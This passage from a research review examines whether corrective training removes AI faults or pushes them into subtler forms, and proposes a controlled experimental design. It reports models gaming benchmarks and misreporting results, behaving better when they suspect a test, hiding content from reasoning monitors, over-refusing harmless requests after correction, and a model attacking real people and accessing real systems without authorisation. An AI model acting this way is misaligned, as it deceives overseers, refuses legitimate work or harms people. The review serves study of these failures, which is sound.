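Reasoning models give a fault another place to remain. If training scores only the final answer, the written reasoning before it might stay harmful. In September 2026, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, proposed a way to measure this. For each harmful request, let $r=1$ if the reasoning is safe and $s=1$ if the answer is safe. Their measure is the share of responses in which the two disagree:

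$$\text{DSAR}=\Pr(r\neq s)$$

Reasoning counts as safe if a judge model finds at least one sentence that both recognises the harm and uses it to refuse or change course, or if a second model finds the reasoning harmless as a whole. Zhou and colleagues call a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer "deceptive safety alignment", but the measure does not assess intent. It also counts mismatches in both directions, including safe reasoning followed by a harmful answer.

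They tested five models on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and SafeChain. In half the tests, they planted harmful text at the start of the reasoning and let the model continue. The table gives the percentage of responses with a mismatch.

| Model | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, planted opening | SafeChain | SafeChain, planted opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
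| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen3 8B | 2.6 | 33.2 | 15.0 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 5.8 | 37.4 | 20.8 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek distillation, Llama 3 8B | 23.6 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen2 14B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 20.2 | 22.0 |

For some models, the direction of the mismatch is clear. With a planted opening on StrongREJECT, 97.4% of Gemma's answers were safe, so at most 2.6% of its responses could have combined safe reasoning with a harmful answer. Nearly all its mismatches were therefore harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model is harder to interpret. It gave harmful answers to 39% of the ordinary StrongREJECT requests, and many of its mismatches may be reasoning that reached a refusal followed by a harmful answer.

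Zhou and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. As evidence, they show that the models' activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones much more sharply at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning. But rewarding only answers can't be the whole explanation. The three DeepSeek models learned by distillation, which imitates the reasoning as well as the answer, yet two of them had the highest mismatch rates on ordinary StrongREJECT requests.

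None of this work tests whether harmful behaviour moved from the answers into the reasoning. To test that, researchers would have to measure whether the reasoning became more harmful after a correction aimed at answers. The harmful reasoning could just as well be left over from before the correction, or be a side effect of reasoning training, like the excuses that Yong and Bach found.

The proposed remedy, SARA, uses reinforcement learning to reward both safe answers and reasoning that recognises the harm. Half the training examples begin with planted harmful reasoning, so the model practises recovering from it, much as in PEARL. SARA substantially reduced mismatches, with and without the planted reasoning, and did not make the models less helpful. But the reward relies on the same kind of judge as the measure, so we should expect some improvement. More generally, penalising visible reasoning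 can teach a model to leave a fault out of what it writes without removing the fault.

### A subtle failure that preference training reduced

A correction can also reduce faults it wasn't meant to fix. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, October 2026) presents a benchmark of advice that is warm but useless. Suppose someone has lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply that tells them to take their time and lean on friends may be kind and accurate, but it doesn't answer the question. Ariel and Laban call this "goal displacement", a term from sociology that is unrelated to displacement as used here.

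Raters detect it by imagining the reply without its purely supportive sentences and checking whether a complete reply remains. The benchmark has 230 scenarios. In the most relevant ones, the user is distressed and faces a practical constraint that rules out the obvious answer.

Ariel and Laban ran these scenarios on three versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. The base model and the version after SFT each failed 34 of the 65 scenarios (52.3%). After DPO, the number of failures fell to 9 (13.8%).

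The opposite of this subtle fault also became less common, so DPO does not seem to have simply pushed the model too far the other way. The benchmark tests for the opposite fault with scenarios in which the user only wants sympathy and the model fails by offering solutions. Most of the drop in these failures came during SFT.

Two language models scored these results, and such judges agree only moderately with people on this measure. Random grading errors are unlikely to explain the fall from 52.3% to 13.8%, but the judges might favour the style that DPO teaches. The aligned version of Qwen 2.5 also failed less often than its base version across all scenarios with a constraint (6.9% against 26.9%).

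The benchmark is newer than the OLMo 2 models, so their developers weren't targeting it. The result is therefore good evidence that preference training doesn't inevitably reward warmth over substance. It is weaker evidence about displacement, because nobody had first suppressed a more obvious form of the same fault.

Missing the user's goal is also a different failure from sycophancy. Of 80 human-scored replies to difficult questions asked without social pressure, 28 were sycophantic, 6 missed the user's goal, and 3 did both, compared with about 2 expected by chance. In related tests, social pressure raised sycophancy by 49 to 66 percentage points but barely changed how often replies missed the goal. Faults that sound alike can be almost independent, and when they are, suppressing one gives no particular reason to expect more of the other.

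### Correcting one failure and checking the rest

The most direct way to look for displacement is to correct one fault and then measure many others, but few researchers do this. For example, He and colleagues mostly measured suppression, durability and capability, and a substitute fault might not show up in any of the three.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, and reduced all ten. However, each of the main runs targeted a single failure, and the checks for side effects covered general knowledge, school maths and following instructions, but not the other nine failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fix for one failure could have caused another without affecting the score.

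They therefore ran a second experiment, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, in which the agents had to improve ten kinds of behaviour together. This list only partly overlaps with the first. The best methods improved all ten, and the researchers found no measurable trade-off among them. But of 340 attempts on the smaller model, 116 improved all ten, while 135 made the model somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests. Nearly all of these increases were too small to be statistically significant.

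This shows that a developer who measures ten faults can find training that reduces them all. But the agents' score rewarded broad improvement, so the result doesn't show what would happen to the other nine faults if a developer measured only one.

Some corrective training made models refuse too many harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0 on the combined safety score but also refused more harmless requests. The best attempt that passed the refusal check scored only 21.6. Of the 73 attempts that the researchers rejected, 69 had failed this check. Jagadeesh and colleagues' beneficial-trait training also increased refusals. Developers need to watch for excessive refusal, but it is a new fault caused by the correction rather than a subtler form of deception or sycophancy.

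Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents optimise a single benchmark. Three teams of agents tried to make a small model resist jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around its refusals), each using a different benchmark. A typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap to a perfect score on its own benchmark in one team, 24% in another and 79% in the third. The winning methods made almost no difference on average to scores on refusal benchmarks the teams had not used. For each team, the score rose on one of these benchmarks and fell on two.

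In a similar test on prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document hijack the model, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on its own benchmark. On a second benchmark it closed only 2%, and on a third the model got slightly worse, widening the gap by 12%. The fault therefore stayed almost unchanged outside the benchmark the agents measured.

The training method can matter as much as the target. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used seven versions of consistency training to make 108 model organisms give consistent outputs across different prompts or samples. The training generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes unstable faults and strengthens those that a model already shows reliably.

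Each organism had only one of these faults, so this isn't displacement. But if a model had both, a developer who used consistency training to stop reward hacking could make the model more sycophantic, and nobody would notice unless the tests covered both faults. Repeating the experiment with both faults in the same model would show whether one falls as the other rises.

### What the evidence shows for each form

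Residue has the best support and appears in several kinds of behaviour. Displacement remains plausible, but no experiment here clearly shows that an output-level correction caused it. The entries below describe what happened to the less visible or untargeted form of each behaviour.

| Corrected or visible form | Less visible or untargeted form | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt racial stereotypes | Stereotypes about dialect speakers | Residue | Hofmann and colleagues |
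| Explicit social bias | Implicit social bias | Residue | *Explicit vs. Implicit* |
| Explicit racial bias | Associations with an ambiguous "black" or "white" | Possible displacement, but all of post-training differed | Sun and colleagues |
| Dialect bias in single ratings | Dialect bias in side-by-side ratings | Mixed, with no control for fine-tuning itself | Kondapally and colleagues |
| Harmful answers | Harmful reasoning | No adequate test | Zhou and colleagues |
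| General preference training | Warm advice that misses the goal | Improvement | Ariel and Laban |
| Failures on one jailbreak benchmark | Failures on other refusal benchmarks | Residue | Chen and colleagues |
| Ten failures trained together | Refusals of harmless requests | More refusals in the highest-scoring attempts | Chen and colleagues |
| Excessive praise | Agreement with false claims | No adequate test | None |

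The last row would matter most to a developer correcting flattery. None of these researchers penalised praise alone and then measured agreement with false claims, although both are easy to score. The lack of clear displacement therefore reflects which experiments people have run as much as how models behave.

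## How to test whether a correction lasts and where the behaviour goes

A developer could use existing methods to test whether penalising praise makes other forms of flattery more common, and whether that increase and the drop in praise last. The hard part is including enough comparisons to rule out explanations unrelated to the correction.

### Naming the behaviour and its other forms

The developer should start by writing down what the behaviour achieves, not what it looks like. Flattery, for example, leaves users happier with their work than an honest assessment would. A model giving feedback on a business plan can achieve this by calling the plan brilliant, leaving out its worst flaw, or mentioning the flaw so gently that the user won't take it seriously. A grader that checks for praise detects only the first of these.

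Before training starts, testers have to list the forms the behaviour could take, because anyone who searches the results afterwards will nearly always find something that got worse. User complaints and the uncorrected model's replies are good sources for this list. It should also include the opposite fault, such as inventing flaws, and an unrelated one, such as arithmetic mistakes. If arithmetic gets worse too, the training has probably damaged the model in general.

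A single measure can miss some kinds of misbehaviour, as tests of Claude Fable 5.2 show. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found almost no cheating in most environments of a benchmark that gives models chances to cheat. But in some runs the model misreported the numbers in its code, slightly but enough to matter. peralice tentatively thinks that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, these behaviours would be residue that the correction didn't remove, but confirming this would require comparing the same model with and without the correction.

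Each form also needs a test with a known answer. For omission, the developer can collect drafts that each contain one serious flaw, and keep only those where the model identifies the flaw when asked neutrally, so that the test doesn't count ignorance as flattery. The developer can then present each draft both as the user's own work and as a stranger's, much as in matched-guise experiments, to measure how much the model's feedback depends on whether it could please the user.

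### Five versions of one model

The developer then trains five versions from the same starting weights:

- **Neither:** a placebo in place of the correction, and no later training.
- **Correction only.**
- **Later training only:** the placebo, then the later training.
- **Both in sequence:** the correction, then the later training.
- **Correction kept:** the correction, then later training in which correction data replace 5% of the usual mix.

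The placebo uses the same prompts and the same number of updates as the correction, but its reward does not depend on flattery. Jagadeesh and colleagues did something similar when they rewarded generic helpfulness on their beneficial-trait conversations. If the correction samples eight replies per prompt, the placebo needs to sample eight as well, because otherwise the extra computation could explain the difference between them.

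The version with only later training shows how the new data affect an uncorrected model. Gupta and colleagues needed such a comparison to discover that much of the apparent erosion they saw also happened in an uncorrected model. The last version tests whether continued correction prevents erosion and whether it also preserves any side effects.

| Outcome | Pattern across the versions |
|---|---|
| Residue | The form is about as common after the correction as after the placebo |
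| Displacement | The form is more common after the correction than after the placebo, by more than renormalisation predicts |
| Reversion | Later training brings the fault back on the same prompts, and in the same style, as in the "neither" version |
| Forgetting | Later training weakens the correction without that pattern, and unrelated habits fade too |

To help identify forgetting, both the correction and the placebo can also teach a harmless habit, such as opening all feedback with a one-sentence summary. If the model keeps this habit but starts flattering again, general overwriting is a poor explanation for the return of flattery.

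### Graders and their blind spots

The developer should score every form of the behaviour at every checkpoint, with graders that weren't used in training. If the developer scores only praise, they can't tell when omission began to rise.

One independent grader isn't enough. When He and colleagues had three other judge models assess their SFT-corrected model, the judges rated 3.75%, 8.25% and 12.05% of its answers misaligned. The judge that gave the highest figure rated the corrected model slightly better than the untouched base model, which it scored at 13.04%. The other two rated the corrected model much worse than the base model. All three ranked SFT, GRPO and PEARL in the same order, so comparisons between corrections may be more reliable than absolute rates.

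Cut-offs can also mislead. Nadaf found that a judge using a 100-point scale gave only about ten different scores, so the share of answers below a cut-off of 30 mostly reflected how often the judge chose one particular score.

A comparison between versions also fails if the grader misses more faults in one than in another. Let $p$ be the true rate of a fault, $s$ the share of faults the grader catches, and $f$ the share of good replies it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

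$$m=sp+f(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the true omission rate rises from 20% to 29%, and the grader catches 70% of omissions and wrongly flags 5% of other replies. The measured rate will rise from 18% to 24%. But if the corrected model's omissions are harder to spot and the grader catches only 45% of them, the measured rate will fall from 18% to 17%.

People should therefore read a random sample of replies from every version, without knowing which version produced each reply, and use the sample to estimate $s$ and $f$ separately for each version. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did a related check when it ran a monitor for cheating on examples that people had found by hand, but it still treats the detected rates as lower bounds. He et al. also warn that judges may be less reliable when a behaviour is subtle or depends on context, which is true of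 selective omission.

### Varying the later training and the context

Testing checkpoints after, say, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 updates of later training would show whether a correction wore off fastest at the start, as elasticity predicts, or faster later on, as limited exploration predicts. A single measurement at the end can't distinguish these patterns.

The kind of training matters at least as much as the amount. Training on maths and code tests whether the correction survives unrelated work, and training on user ratings tests whether it survives an objective that may reward flattery. Mixing 1–2% contrary examples into useful data comes closest to a realistic mistake in a training mix, and retraining on flattering replies tests whether the behaviour can be reactivated. Comparing SFT with reinforcement learning on the same material would also be useful, since they seem to affect refusals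 differently.

With five runs of each version, testing these four kinds of later training would take 60 runs, plus ten for the correction and placebo. That could require a lot of compute. Plaut's experiments took about 400 GPU-days, even though they used only one benchmark and models with at most 14 billion parameters. A developer without enough compute for the full design should drop some kinds of later training before reducing the number of runs of each version, because a few well-measured comparisons are more useful than many noisy ones.

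A developer can test whether a correction holds in different contexts without further training. The tests should cover short and long chats, casual and expert users, and conversations in which an earlier reply was already flattering. They should also include prompts that closely resemble the setting where the fault first appeared, because such prompts exposed the faults that remained in Dubiński and colleagues' models. If a model learned to flatter from exchanges about personal poems, for example, the tests should include poems in the same layout and tone. A developer with access to the activations could also add a "flattery" direction at increasing strengths, as Nadaf did for misalignment, to see whether the correction has removed the tendency or only suppressed it.

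### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 400 drafts, half of them personal writing and half business plans. Each draft has a serious flaw that the model can identify. The correction penalises only overt praise, and the later training is 3,000 updates on maths and code. The developer trains each version five times and collects ten replies per draft from each run. The figures are invented, and the rates are percentages of replies, averaged over the runs.

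| | Neither | Correction only | Later training only | Both in sequence | Correction kept | Persistence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt praise | 40 | 5 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 76% |
| Selective omission | 20 | 29 | 21 | 28 | 30 | 88% (of an increase) |
| Softened criticism | 30 | 28 | 31 | 30 | 28 | 33% (too noisy to report) |

A reply can contain praise along with either of the other forms. Every reply that neither omits nor softens the flaw states it clearly.

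For praise, most of the correction lasted. The persistence score is $(42-14)/(42-5)$, or 76%, with the later-training-only version as the baseline. Later training raised praise by nine points in the corrected model but only two in the uncorrected one, so the new data alone don't explain most of the corrected model's rise.

To tell forgetting from reversion, the developer looks at where the praise came back. In the "neither" version, 65% of replies to personal writing contained overt praise, against 15% of replies to business plans. The correction reduced both to 5%. After later training they were 21% and 7%, so the praise had returned mainly where it had been most common. The habit of opening with a summary hardly changed, falling from 95% to 93%. This pattern looks like reversion, but it doesn't establish a pull from pretraining, because a weakened correction would also expose the old behaviour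 where it had been strongest. Repeating the later training on a model that was originally blunt and had learned to flatter would help identify the cause.

Omission rose from 20% to 29% when the developer penalised praise, which could be displacement or renormalisation. Suppose that in the "neither" version, 27.5% of replies with praise omitted the flaw, compared with 15% of replies without it. If the penalty had only made praising replies rarer, the omission rate should have been

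$$0.05\times 27.5\%+0.95\times 15\%\approx 16\%$$

Renormalisation should therefore have caused a fall, so the rise is displacement. (A real analysis should make this calculation for each draft separately.) Most of the rise survived later training, so a high persistence score can mean that an unwanted change has lasted.

Softened criticism barely changed, so it counts as residue. Its persistence score of 33% comes from dividing a one-point difference by a three-point difference, and both could easily be noise. Nadaf's rule is to report a ratio only when the confidence interval for its denominator excludes zero, and this ratio would fail that test.

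Measured by praise alone, the correction cut flattery by almost 90%, but the share of replies that clearly stated the flaw fell from 50% to 43%. Keeping the correction in the later training mix held praise at 5% but also kept omission at 30%. Continued correction is good protection only if it rewards the right behaviour. Here, the developer would do better to reward replies for stating the flaw clearly, then repeat the test.

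### How certain is the rise in omission?

The developer can pair each correction run with a placebo run that uses the same random seed, the number that fixes chance details such as the order of the training examples. Suppose the rise in omission in the five pairs was 4, 7, 9, 11 and 14 points. The mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 3.8, so the 95% confidence interval is

$$9\pm 2.78\times\frac{3.8}{\sqrt5}=9\pm4.7$$

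or roughly 4 to 14 points. The multiplier of 2.78 allows for having only five pairs. With three pairs and the same spread, the margin would be about 9.5 points, and the developer could not rule out that the correction had no effect.

Nadaf counts prompts, not replies, as the independent observations, because ten replies to the same draft tend to resemble each other. Treating all 4,000 replies in a run as independent would make the result look too precise, with a margin of only 1.9 points for a single pair. Counting prompts would raise that margin to 3.9 points if the change in omission varied between drafts with a standard deviation of 40 points. Even this wider margin would describe only one pair of trained models, whereas the developer wants to know what the correction does whenever someone applies it.

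Plaut's confidence intervals account jointly for variation between tasks, judges and seeds. Average persistence was 84%, with an interval of 79–90% under one KL penalty and 76–94% under the other. For Qwen 2.5 7B alone, the interval under the stronger penalty was 81–138%. These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because there were only two judges and three seeds to resample.

The choice of prompts can matter even more than their number. According to Nadaf, the study that discovered emergent misalignment found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers fixed in advance. A developer should choose the drafts before seeing any results and use the same ones for every version.

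Testing many forms makes false alarms more likely. If a correction had no effect on 20 independent forms, and the developer tested each at the usual 5% level, there would be a 64% chance that at least one change would look significant. Holm's correction limits this risk by comparing the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. The rise in omission has a p-value of about 0.006, which passes the first threshold if the developer planned to test three forms (0.017) but fails it if they planned to test 20 (0.0025). It therefore makes sense to name a few main forms in advance and treat any other change as a lead to check with new drafts and new runs.

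### When the model suspects a test

The design assumes that the model behaves the same way in test conversations as in real ones, which is becoming harder to defend. In 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

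The figure makes a low fault rate much weaker evidence, even though a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or behaving differently. Suppose a test of 1,000 conversations finds ten faults, and the model suspects a test in 960 of them. The overall fault rate is 1%, but if all ten faults came from the other 40 conversations, the rate without suspicion would be 25%. Finding no faults would still leave a lot of doubt. No faults in 1,000 representative conversations would put the true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but no faults in 40 would only put it below about 7%.

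In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice measured how a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is in a benchmark. On a task where Fable 5.2 often cheated, adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark cut cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. This result comes from one task, and the model may have suspected a test even without the line. Still, on this evidence, a test openly labelled as one would understate the newer model's cheating about fivefold.

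Comparing versions of the same model removes this problem only if all versions are equally likely to treat a prompt as a test and react in the same way when they do. A correction might break that condition, since its training prompts may closely resemble the later test prompts. The model could then learn to be frank when a conversation looks like a test and to flatter otherwise. Changing the length or tone of the conversation wouldn't reveal this context-bound suppression if every variation still looked like a test.

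*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more formally that any cue correlated with being in a test, such as the structure of the prompts, is enough to let a model behave differently there. The model could be doing this strategically, or the correction could have overfitted to the kind of prompts evaluators write. These two cases look identical within the test, so no finite set of test results can establish how the model behaves elsewhere.

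Developers should measure how often each version of a model suspects it is being tested, and estimate how that suspicion affects its behaviour. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often awareness of a test shaped Mythos 5.2's choices without saying whether it made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is harder to tell why behaviour improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of their training or because they suspected a test.

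One approach is to reduce the model's awareness that it is being evaluated and see whether its behaviour changes. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes two cases in which misbehaviour rose as a result. OpenAI and Apollo Research removed awareness of the evaluation from a model's chain of thought, and Anthropic suppressed related activations. The paper argues that suspicion can also increase misbehaviour, because some of it may be a performance for researchers who seem to want it. A developer therefore can't assume that the true fault rate is higher than the measured one.

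A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect measure of whether it suspects a test, because it may recognise one without mentioning it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网, recent models in AISI's tests were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Using real conversations as prompts, with users' permission and personal details removed, should help more than asking the model what it thinks is happening.

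A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a weaker reason to dismiss its faults than to doubt its good behaviour. AISI investigated an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. So if a corrected model still flatters in a test it has recognised, the developer should count that as a failure.

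### What red-teaming adds

A fixed set of drafts can only measure the forms of the behaviour that somebody listed. Red-teamers can adapt their approach and may find forms nobody expected, such as a model that criticises a plan honestly but always recommends going ahead with it. They should spend equal time on each version of the model without knowing which is which. If they found a new form only in the corrected version, the correction may have displaced the behaviour into that form. The developer could then measure it at every saved checkpoint, but would still need to confirm the result with new runs because the form was not on the original list.

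If the red-teamers find nothing, the fault may still be there. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude might have had internet access during security tests, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. A fourth case was in a set of transcripts with internet access that the AI-driven search had overlooked, so reading the first 141,000 more carefully would not have found it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity.

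A random sample can miss rare faults. If none of 2,000 randomly chosen conversations contained a fault, the true rate would probably be below 0.15%, which still allows up to 1,500 faulty conversations a day in a product with a million daily conversations. A red team can't claim even that bound, because its prompts cover the situations its members thought to try rather than a random sample of conversations.

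A developer can find out how much a failed search is worth by planting known faults. Suppose the red team examines ten models with hidden forms of flattery and detects seven. If the developer initially thought it equally likely that the real model did or didn't have such a fault, a failed search would lower that probability from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.3}{0.5\times0.3+0.5\times1}\approx23\%$$

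This assumes that the team finds real faults as easily as planted ones. A fault that had already survived a correction and several rounds of grading would probably be harder to find, so 23% is likely too low.
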